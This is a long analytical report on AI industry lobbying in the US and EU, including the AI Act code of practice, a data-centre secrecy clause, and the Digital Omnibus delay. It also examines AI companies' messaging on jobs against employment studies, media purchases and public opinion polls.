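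Election results also reveal little about the spending's effect on politicians who were never attacked, such as any state legislators whom Leading the Future frightened out of proposing AI bills. There are some signs that politicians can openly defy these groups and survive politically. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and still moved up to the state Senate.

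On 3 November voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results are easier to interpret than those of candidate races because people voted on the question directly, without a candidate's party or personality affecting their choice. But campaigners tend to force votes where they expect to win, so the results overstate opposition in the country as a whole. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and people who vote against a data centre for those reasons may have no view on whether the federal government should override California's AI laws.

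## Lobbying in the European Union

Companies can influence an EU rule at several stages. The European Commission drafts laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 member governments, amend and pass them. The Commission then writes much of the technical detail, while expert groups and standards bodies work out what companies have to do in practice. Some of the industry's clearest gains come from these later stages, which few journalists follow.

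### What Brussels makes lobbyists disclose

The European Parliament, Council and Commission share a Transparency Register, in which organisations state their aims and estimate their yearly lobbying budgets. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) counted 17,269 organisations in it in April 2026. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish the meetings and minutes. Members of Parliament must also publish their meetings, but they may see unregistered lobbyists. Only slightly more than half of the members log organisations under their registered names, so a company's meetings are hard to count.

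In Brussels, unlike in Washington, anyone can look up a company's meetings with a commissioner, but the lobbying budgets that companies declare are much less reliable than American spending reports. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) identifies at least 16 implausibly high figures among 189 corporate budgets of €1 million or more. LobbyControl also suspects that some large lobby groups report too little, and it wants a legally binding register with real penalties.

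Access to the European Commission is concentrated. The Commission logged 27,523 lobby meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, and 500 organisations, about 3 percent of those registered, took part in 47 percent of the meetings. NGOs took part in 16 percent.

Companies also lobby through trade associations such as DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A member can make the same request in its own name and through the association. Companies also help write technical standards. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that employees of companies and consultancies held more than half the seats on the committee drafting standards for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

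### €151 million, but not all for AI

AFP's figures for European lobbying, €151 million a year and a 55 percent rise since 2021, come from an October 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The two groups added up budgets in the register and got €97 million for 2021, €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). EU consumer prices rose by about a fifth over the four years, so the real increase was somewhat more than a quarter.

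The €151 million total covers 733 digital industry groups, not only AI companies (TechCentral.ie, 2025). *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists the ten biggest spenders, which include Samsung and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), but companies don't divide their budgets by topic, so nobody can say how much of the total went on AI.

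OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not among the ten. Germany keeps a separate register for lobbying of its own parliament and government, and OpenAI's entry there suggests a small operation. The entry, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (Bundestag lobby register, 2026), reports spending of between €180,001 and €190,000 for 2025 and names six lobbyists, whose combined work that year equalled a quarter of one full-time job. OpenAI's two stated aims are a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany and a German AI safety institute.

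A small company can still get meetings at the European Commission. A request for documents by Pouré lists three that Mistral had with commissioners or their staff in 2025. One was with Stéphane Séjourné, the industry commissioner and a former French foreign minister close to President Macron.

### The code of practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. All of these developers must document their models and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it obeys the law.

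Independent experts led the drafting from late 2024, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners could comment. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. In early 2025, Google and Meta publicly attacked the drafts, arguing that they went beyond the law. Google objected to the copyright rules and compulsory external testing, among other things.

The final code, published in July 2025, gave AI companies part of what they wanted. Developers must obey machine-readable instructions on websites not to copy their content, but the code only encourages developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Early drafts required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final code dropped that requirement and lists four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.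 It still requires outside testing, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that look for a qualified tester and can't find one.

In Tech Policy Press, Paul Nemitz cites an investigation in which the same two campaign groups found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had shaped the code and greatly weakened it. The discrimination change supports this. But Meta refused to sign the final version. It would have had little reason to refuse if the industry had simply written the code for itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed.

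The Commission didn't deny that companies had influenced the code. When it came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, presented the involvement of AI stakeholders as a strength and said the code met their needs. Officials have since treated the code as a real constraint. In April 2026 Anthropic was talking to the Commission about cybersecurity models it had not released in the EU. A Commission spokesman said Anthropic had committed to the code and so had to assess and mitigate risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026).

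### How data centre figures became secret

The second case began with a 2023 EU law that requires data centre operators to report their energy and water use. The Commission had to write the detailed rules, and in its December 2023 draft it proposed publishing the data only in aggregate.

In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope each proposed the same new article, which would classify all information on individual data centres as confidential, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner 2026). Video Games Europe, whose members include Microsoft, also lobbied for the change, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. The article appeared almost word for word in the final rules that March. It orders the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for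 individual data centres". AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares Microsoft's wording with the Commission's and finds that a passage in the preamble was also copied.

The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. But the draft limited only what the Commission would publish, while the new article was also meant to stop people from getting the figures through freedom of information requests. An anonymous official said the Commission had considered the feedback and "adopted a text reflecting it, as per usual practice". Microsoft said it supports more transparency while protecting confidential business information.

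Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

People close to the Commission said each site's figures were kept secret because operators might stop reporting if the public could see them. Even with this secrecy, only 36 percent of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported. The Commission considers 80 percent of the data reliable. If the errors are spread evenly, it has good figures for less than a third of eligible sites. Nemitz adds that Microsoft and Google submitted blank forms or nothing for their Dutch data centres, citing business confidentiality.

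In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). In a July reply published by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO (2026), officials answered questions about a newer data centre plan and referred the Microsoft matter to the Commission's energy department, which had written the 2024 rules. The Commission plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres, but they will cover only a few indicators.

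Microsoft has also asked for faster building permits. In October 2025 it met an EU official and called for "capping deadlines". That December, the Commission proposed fixed deadlines for the authorities and a 90-day limit on consulting local communities. This is weaker evidence of influence than a copied article, because Amazon had also lobbied for faster permits and the Commission was already reducing bureaucracy for many industries.

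### Delaying the AI Act

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. American technology companies also wanted a delay, and the Trump administration supported them. Kroet reported on 29 October that the Commission was not considering a pause.

Three weeks later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws that would postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The Commission argued that the technical standards were late, so companies would not know how to comply. It had tested its ideas at five workshops. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and 9 civil society organisations among the 138 participants.

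In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates:

- The rules for most high-risk systems move from August 2026 to December 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices move from August 2027 to August 2028.
- The deal adds a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The companies got a delay of 12 to 16 months instead of two years. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. OpenAI and Mistral therefore gained mainly through customers, such as banks and employers, that now have longer to prepare.

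In January, OpenAI had welcomed the Commission's steps "to ease compliance timelines for local players". In a paper for the Irish government, which was about to take over the Council's rotating presidency, Meta wrote that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

Both OpenAI and Mistral lobbied to soften the AI Act before it passed. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) draws on documents the magazine obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. It came out after Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral lobbied fiercely for looser rules while negotiating a partnership with Microsoft. The overlap was awkward because Mistral presented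 itself as Europe's alternative to American technology.

### Mistral's plan and OpenAI's European proposals

Arthur Mensch presented Mistral AI's 22 measures in Brussels on 7 April 2026, the day after OpenAI published its industrial policy paper. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2026) call the plan concrete in *Can Europe have its AI moment?*, and it is more specific than OpenAI's paper. For example, Mistral proposes a four-year visa for AI specialists, which officials would process within 15 working days and for which the company would pay €1,000. The other measures cover investment, simpler regulation, public purchasing, data and computing power.

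The measures on purchasing would help Mistral most. EU institutions would have to use European AI unless no viable European option existed, and European-controlled companies would get preference in public contracts for critical technologies. Businesses that adopted certified European infrastructure would get a 20 percent tax credit, or 30 percent if they were small or in a strategic sector. Mistral sells AI models and computing power. It values public purchasing in the EU at €2 trillion a year, 1 percent of which is €20 billion. Mensch has said that such purchasing may decide the "survival" of European technology (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Public procurement critical for the 'survival' of European tech, Mistral CEO says*).

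Two of Mistral's other proposals would impose obligations on AI companies. Every commercial provider of AI models in Europe would pay a levy on its revenue into a fund for culture. In return, the companies could train on anything openly available on the web without being liable for copyright infringement, which might be worth more to them than the levy. Mistral would also require AI providers with revenue above €500 million to submit independently checked figures on carbon, water and other resources before they could win public contracts. This requirement runs counter to the secrecy Microsoft obtained for data centres.

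Mistral's proposals on regulation are closer to what the rest of the industry wants. New rules would not apply until the standards and guidelines for them were ready. This is fair to a start-up that can't risk guessing what a law means, but it would also give companies a reason to delay the standards, and industry supplies many of the people who write them.

In its first economic blueprint for the EU, in 2025, OpenAI supported the AI Act's safety aims but asked for simpler rules and more investment, as heise online's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU* reports. It also proposed a €1 billion fund for pilot projects, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later published a list of 20 ideas from a hackathon it held, including "Relentless Harmonisation" of the single market.

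In OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0*, published in January 2026, Lehane argues that Europe's primary challenge is a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. OpenAI measures this partly by how much reasoning its models do for a typical paying ChatGPT user. By that measure, EU countries average 17 percent above the rest of the world. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the user gets more work done, and a government that tried to close the gap would increase the use of OpenAI's product.

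The table compares these arguments with those in the April paper.

| | OpenAI for Europe, January 2026 | Mistral, April 2026 | OpenAI's April paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Too little use of AI, and uneven gains | Dependence on foreign technology | Disruption from superintelligence, and concentrated gains |
| Route to growth | Wider and more advanced use | European developers and data centres | Rapid progress in AI, with the gains shared |
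| Jobs | Training credits and certificates for workers | New skilled jobs, and a shortage of AI experts | Losses in some jobs and whole industries |
| Public money | Vouchers for small firms and nonprofits | Purchasing, tax credits and research funds | Safety nets, partly from higher taxes on capital |

Mistral proposes tax credits for retraining but nothing for people who lose their jobs to AI. OpenAI's January recommendations on work are also about skills, and Lehane presents AI as a remedy for weak productivity and an ageing population. Three months later, the same department told Americans that whole industries might be disrupted. The difference is partly due to the audience, since European countries already have stronger safety nets and EU officials worry more about falling behind. But a Spanish call centre worker faces much the same technology as an American one. In June, OpenAI addressed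 job changes in Europe more directly in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, a paper on which occupations and regions may change first. Its foreword (Richmond, 2026) is calmer than the April paper and stresses that "economies do not reorganize overnight".

### Is it the oil and tobacco playbook?

Margarida Silva of SOMO compares the methods of large technology companies with those of the oil and tobacco industries. Tobacco companies paid for research and supposedly independent groups to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking kills, and oil companies did something similar with climate change. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that large technology companies have likewise gone well beyond standard engagement with policymakers.

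In 2024 Meta coordinated "EU needs AI", an open letter presented as representing European businesses. According to LobbyControl, at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. The data centre clause kept environmental information from the public, so it resembles the oil industry's conduct more directly than the letter does.

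The comparison with tobacco companies fits AI developers less well on the question of harm. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was deadly, while OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warn that theirs could be catastrophic. Another difference is that governments want AI to succeed.

Officials also need the companies' knowledge. Global Witness, a campaign group critical of the technology lobby, accepts that the companies "have deep expertise on digital issues" and that lawmakers should consult them. Their expertise is a good reason to let developers help with a code on testing advanced models, since few other people have tested one. It is a poor defence of the data centre clause, which the companies used to keep information from the public.

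LobbyControl wants a "firewall" between officials and technology lobbyists, like the limits the EU has accepted on contact with the tobacco industry. For AI, that would cut off the people who draft safety rules from those who run the tests. It might not have stopped the data centre clause, because Microsoft requested it in an ordinary consultation. A narrower remedy would require the Commission to publish, with every final text, which passages it took from a lobbyist and why. For the data centre clause, journalists worked this out two years after the rule took effect.

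## What AI companies tell the public about jobs, and what polls show

AI companies tell the public that AI will create jobs, raise productivity, displace many workers, and give individuals more power. All of this could be true at once, for different people. But a government will pass different laws depending on whether it expects a jobs boom or mass unemployment.

### What each message asks of lawmakers

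OpenAI argued in its October 2025 submission to the White House that building AI infrastructure would create jobs. An analysis it commissioned estimated that its building plans over five years would need 20 percent of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. OpenAI also expected the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure to add more than 5 percent to GDP over three years. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions to support union jobs and apprenticeships, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI uses this message to ask lawmakers for electricity, permits and training. But most of the skilled workers it would need already have jobs, so its plans would increase the total number of jobs in these trades only if more people entered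 them.

Anthropic has given the starkest warning of job losses. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment at that level would leave 17 to 34 million people out of work in a US labour force of about 170 million. Amodei said that AI's producers "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He asked lawmakers for stronger safety nets and new ways to share the gains. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Anthropic was the first leading developer to publish an economic policy framework. The framework matches policies to scenarios of AI's economic impact.

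Meta prefers to talk about individual power. In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". OpenAI (2025) used similar language in an infrastructure blueprint that September, calling AI "a tool to scale human capabilities, not control them" and saying access to it should be a right. Lawmakers who accept this message need to do little more than keep AI widely available and perhaps pay for people to use it.

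| Message | What it asks of lawmakers | Related ideas in the April paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates jobs | Electricity, permits, training in skilled trades | Grid expansion |
| AI displaces workers | Safety nets, new taxes, shared ownership | Adaptive safety nets, tax base, Public Wealth Fund, care work |
| AI empowers individuals | Cheap access and few limits on use | Right to AI, AI-first entrepreneurs |

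The April paper relies mainly on the prospect that AI will displace workers. OpenAI introduced it by writing that AI would "fundamentally reshape work, knowledge, and production", and most of the paper's remedies for workers make sense only if many of them lose income.

### A calmer study, ten days later

On 16 April OpenAI gave Axios an early look at a study of which jobs AI might change. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported that workers might not necessarily be among the first to lose their jobs in a downturn, and that AI could increase demand for some kinds of work. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* interpreted the study similarly.

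The study sorts 921 occupations, which cover about 148 million US jobs, by asking up to three questions about each. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* sets them out as a decision tree:

1. Can workers in this occupation use AI extensively? If not, the job faces less immediate change (46 percent of jobs).
2. Will AI probably reduce the number of workers needed? If not, the occupation may grow (12 percent).
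3. Could the work continue with much less human involvement? If not, the job will reorganise (24 percent). If so, it faces high automation risk (18 percent, or about 27 million jobs).

The answer to the question about worker numbers depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets each tutor teach 25 percent more pupils. The country will need more tutors if cheaper lessons attract 40 percent more pupils, but fewer if they attract only 10 percent more. Nobody knows in advance how customers will respond, so the 12 percent is a judgement about future demand as well as technology.

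Morningstar's summary of the study lists software engineering among the jobs that could grow. But OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists software developers among those likely to reorganise, a category in which fewer workers may be enough.

OpenAI published that second account on 25 April, the day AFP accused the industry of reassuring people about jobs. Its global affairs department had now asked for emergency benefits in a paper and published a study whose categories, it stressed, "are not predictions" of job losses. The two are compatible, because the paper is about preparing for superintelligence and the study is about the near term. But someone who read only the paper would get a very different idea of what OpenAI expects from someone who read only the study. OpenAI's European version of the study is milder still. Richmond puts 14 percent of EU employment in the category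 with the highest automation potential, four points below the US share, and 27 percent in jobs likely to reorganise.

### Did OpenAI hold back bad news?

Four months before the study, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. The magazine cited four people familiar with the matter and said at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company.

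Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should discuss hard subjects but was not only a research institution. Because it was putting AI into the world, he wrote, people expected it to take responsibility for the results and to build solutions. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on both AI's benefits and the disruption it might cause.

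Kwon's answer is a reasonable account of a company's purpose, but it doesn't rule out what Cunningham described. A company that feels responsible for solutions may well delay a paper that identifies a problem but offers no solution. The April study counts partly in OpenAI's favour because it includes an uncomfortable figure, 27 million jobs at high risk, and warns that unemployment data may miss early effects. It can't settle the matter, since the complaint was about findings that OpenAI allegedly did not publish. OpenAI could answer the complaint better by letting outside economists analyse its usage data and publish whatever they find.

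### What has happened to employment

The best studies up to early 2026 found little effect of AI on employment as a whole and worrying signs for young workers.

For *Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. A reduction of that size in the 148 million jobs in OpenAI's study would be about a million jobs, a small fraction of what Amodei warned of. The executives' forecasts could be wrong, however, and the survey couldn't include competitors that don't exist yet.

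Denmark has better data on individual workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 percent. But their data end in 2024, before agents could take on long tasks.

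Research on young Americans is less reassuring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022, relative to people the same age in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison accounts for problems that affect a whole firm, such as a drop in sales. It doesn't fully rule out other reasons for weaker demand in particular jobs, such as technology companies having hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic.

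Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked for the same pattern in government survey data in March 2026. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent, a barely statistically significant result. The unemployment finding deserves some extra trust because it fits poorly with what Anthropic's chief executive has been telling the public.

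OpenAI's study similarly found that since early 2024 unemployment has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in those OpenAI considers most at risk, although ChatGPT use is about three times as common in the most at-risk occupations as in the workforce generally. Unemployment in an occupation can stay low even when hiring is weak, because statisticians assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. If accounting firms stop hiring juniors but dismiss nobody, unemployment among bookkeepers doesn't rise, because graduates who have never worked aren't counted as unemployed bookkeepers.

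The claim about productivity has solid support in some jobs. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents using the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The study didn't establish whether the company would later need fewer agents.

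It also supports the idea that AI gives individuals more power, at least for beginners. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* adds evidence of "task crossover", in which people use AI to do work that used to belong to another occupation. A marketer can fix a website without waiting for a developer, and a salesperson can explore data that might once have gone to an analyst. This is a gain for the marketer and the salesperson, as OpenAI says. But the developer and the analyst each lose a request, and enough lost requests can lead to someone losing a job. The empowerment message and the displacement warning can therefore describe the same event.

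Amodei's forecast has not come true, but its deadline is not until 2030. Construction workers have gained jobs, but job creation across the whole economy is unproven. These studies mostly cover chatbots and early agents, so they provide little evidence about 2027.

### A talk show, advertisements and paid creators

OpenAI bought TBPN, the talk show that AFP mentioned, on 2 April 2026, four days before it published the policy paper. John Coogan and Jordi Hays present the show live for three hours a day and cover technology companies in the style of sports news. Its guests have included Zuckerberg, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

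OpenAI bought the tech talk show TBPN for a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026). Even $100 million would be 100 times the cash OpenAI later awarded in research grants on the April paper's ideas. Advertising revenue can't explain the purchase. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that TBPN expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and hoped for $15 million in 2026, and that OpenAI would wind the advertising business down. Fortune suggested that OpenAI wanted a channel for its own marketing, which it had struggled with for over a year.

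TBPN belongs to what OpenAI calls its "strategy org" and reports to Lehane, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). Lehane is therefore in charge of the talk show, the policy paper and OpenAI's lobbying. OpenAI promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and running their programme, and Coogan said on air, "We can say whatever we want because we're live". The hosts still know who pays them, even if nobody censors them. Axios also warned that executives from rival companies may stop appearing on the show. TBPN's viewers are mostly people who already follow technology and finance, so the show can influence investors and founders more easily than workers worried about their jobs.

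Television advertising reaches ordinary workers, such as bookkeepers. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, *Introducing the Intelligence Age* (February 2025), showed a series of inventions that began with fire and ended with ChatGPT. Its 2026 Super Bowl advertisement promoted its coding tool with a message of empowerment, "You can just build things". Neither advertisement mentioned the risk of job losses that OpenAI was describing to officials.

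CNBC reported in February 2026 that Microsoft and Google were paying some online creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for long-term promotion of their AI products. Most of this is ordinary product marketing, but Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, has a more political purpose. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million advertising campaign to promote AI and a national regulatory framework, and WIRED later reported that it was paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. Viewers can discount an advertisement more easily than the opinion of a creator they trust, especially if the creator doesn't mention the payment.

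### Data centres become "compute campuses"

On 1 November, VandeHei and Allen described the public relations campaign OpenAI had planned for after the midterms. It included mandatory "speed limits" for powerful models and ideas for supporting workers through disruption, widening access to training and making it easier to start a business. By their account, OpenAI wanted to convey that it was building AI for people, "not to displace people". The campaign kept some of the remedies OpenAI had proposed in April, when it asked the government to prepare for displacement, but put opportunity first.

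Lehane was partly addressing politicians who might run for president in 2028 when he said it wouldn't be good enough for them "just to say 'AI bad'", and that voters would look for another Franklin Roosevelt or Abraham Lincoln. OpenAI also planned to propose state laws that would give residents a say in data centre projects and in the benefits they receive. Meta was working on its ties with Democrats.

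The most conspicuous part of OpenAI's plan was to rename data centres "AI compute campuses". OpenAI introduced the name on 5 November, two days after voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The company argues that the name reflects an economic role beyond the buildings, because specialised equipment and repeated hardware upgrades create lasting work for skilled workers and local suppliers (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*).

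A promise of "thousands of jobs", such as the one for OpenAI's project in Pike County, Ohio, means little unless it says when there will be that many, because many of the jobs may end with construction. Suppose a site needs 2,000 people for three years of construction and 200 to run it afterwards. Construction would provide 6,000 years of work, and the finished site would take 30 years to provide as much, or less time if it were regularly upgraded.

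Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse" and that a new name works best after the product has improved. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought the name might confuse residents at first but wouldn't change how they felt about "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood".

In its National Community Compact, OpenAI promises to pay for the electricity and infrastructure its sites need, with financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancels a project. It also promises to provide independent noise studies, to report its water and electricity use, and not to make nondisclosure agreements a condition of talks with public officials. Residents could check whether it keeps most of these promises. In Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI has committed $80 million on top of its taxes, including $4.8 million for free school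 meals, about $340 for each of the county's 14,000 pupils.

OpenAI's promise to give residents a say covers future sites that it "owns and operates". The data centre in Saline, Michigan, drew protests in July, and another company, Related Digital, is developing it for Oracle and OpenAI. If OpenAI keeps renting much of its computing power from partners, the promise may not help many of the people who live next to the servers it uses.

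### What polls show

Americans were pessimistic about AI and jobs before OpenAI published its paper, and they had become more pessimistic. The table leaves out polls that asked only about AI in general.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | 64% fewer, 5% more |
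| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | US adults | Will advances in AI increase or decrease the number of job opportunities? | 56% decrease |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 US adults | Are you concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned |
| Opinium for the Trades Union Congress, 2025 | about 2,600 UK adults | Are you concerned about the effect of AI and new technology on your job? | 51% concerned |
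| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | Same as in April 2025 | 70% decrease |

The questions are paraphrased except where a pollster's wording is well known. Reuters/Ipsos, for example, asked whether AI would "put too many people out of work permanently", as quoted in Kritik Bakis' *America Isn’t Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs*.

Only the two Quinnipiac polls show a trend, because they used the same question and the same kind of sample. The 14-point rise in 11 months is far larger than sampling error would produce. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is similar to the later Quinnipiac figure, but it measures whether people are concerned about mass unemployment, not whether they expect it. People also worry more about the economy than about themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 30 percent of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from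 21 percent.

Polling from after April shows no sign that the public has become more optimistic. EconoTimes' *Open Frontier Proposes Federal AI Plan to Expand Work Access* (2026) reported in November on a survey of voters in Michigan, Nevada and South Carolina. It found that 73 percent used AI, but few expected much local job creation or public benefit. The survey can't be used to extend Quinnipiac's trend because it covered only three states and asked about local jobs. It also came from an organisation that was promoting its own plan for jobs and training. Still, it suggests that people can use AI regularly and doubt that it will benefit their town.

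Europeans hold more mixed views. In a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people in the EU, 62 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively and 70 percent thought these technologies improved productivity, but 84 percent said they needed careful management. In Britain, the Opinium poll found that 62 percent of people aged 25 to 34 were concerned, a higher share than among all adults. Both surveys predate OpenAI's paper, and each measured opinion only once.

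### Do the messages change minds?

We can't tell from the polling trend whether the companies' campaign worked, because we don't know what people would have thought without it. Pessimism rose by 14 points in the Quinnipiac polls while companies were spending heavily on reassurance. The reassurance worked if pessimism would otherwise have risen by 20 points, but backfired if it would have risen by only 8. Layoffs, new models, electricity bills and Amodei's warnings may also have affected the same people's views in those months. Companies also tend to start campaigns when opinion is turning against them, which makes even an effective campaign look like a failure.

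In Pew's longest series on AI, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life was 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the year after ChatGPT's release, long before OpenAI bought a talk show or its president funded a super PAC. Looking only at 2023 to 2025 could mislead someone into crediting the industry with halting the rise, when concern may have levelled off on its own. Too few people will have read OpenAI's 13-page April paper for a national poll to detect its effect.

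Experiments avoid these problems by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which American workers read about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang and Anil Menon later told 2,440 US adults that highly capable AI might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date they were given had little effect on their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income.

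These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes warnings about jobs will build support for the remedies in OpenAI's paper. People may accept that the threat is real without changing their politics. But one short text is a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and a worker who has lost a job may respond very differently.

Warnings about job losses can also discourage political engagement. In a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS, Armin Granulo and colleagues analysed a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries and found that more of them saw AI as replacing jobs than as creating them. They then ran experiments in Britain and the United States, with about 1,200 people in each country. Participants who read that AI would replace workers trusted democracy less, and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI, than those who read that it would create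 jobs. If this effect holds outside experiments, a company that predicts mass displacement could leave the public more frightened but less likely to demand rules.

None of these experiments tested a company's own advertising, a TBPN broadcast or the phrase "compute campus". OpenAI could test the phrase cheaply by asking one random group about a data centre and another about a compute campus with the same water use, power use and number of jobs. It would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.
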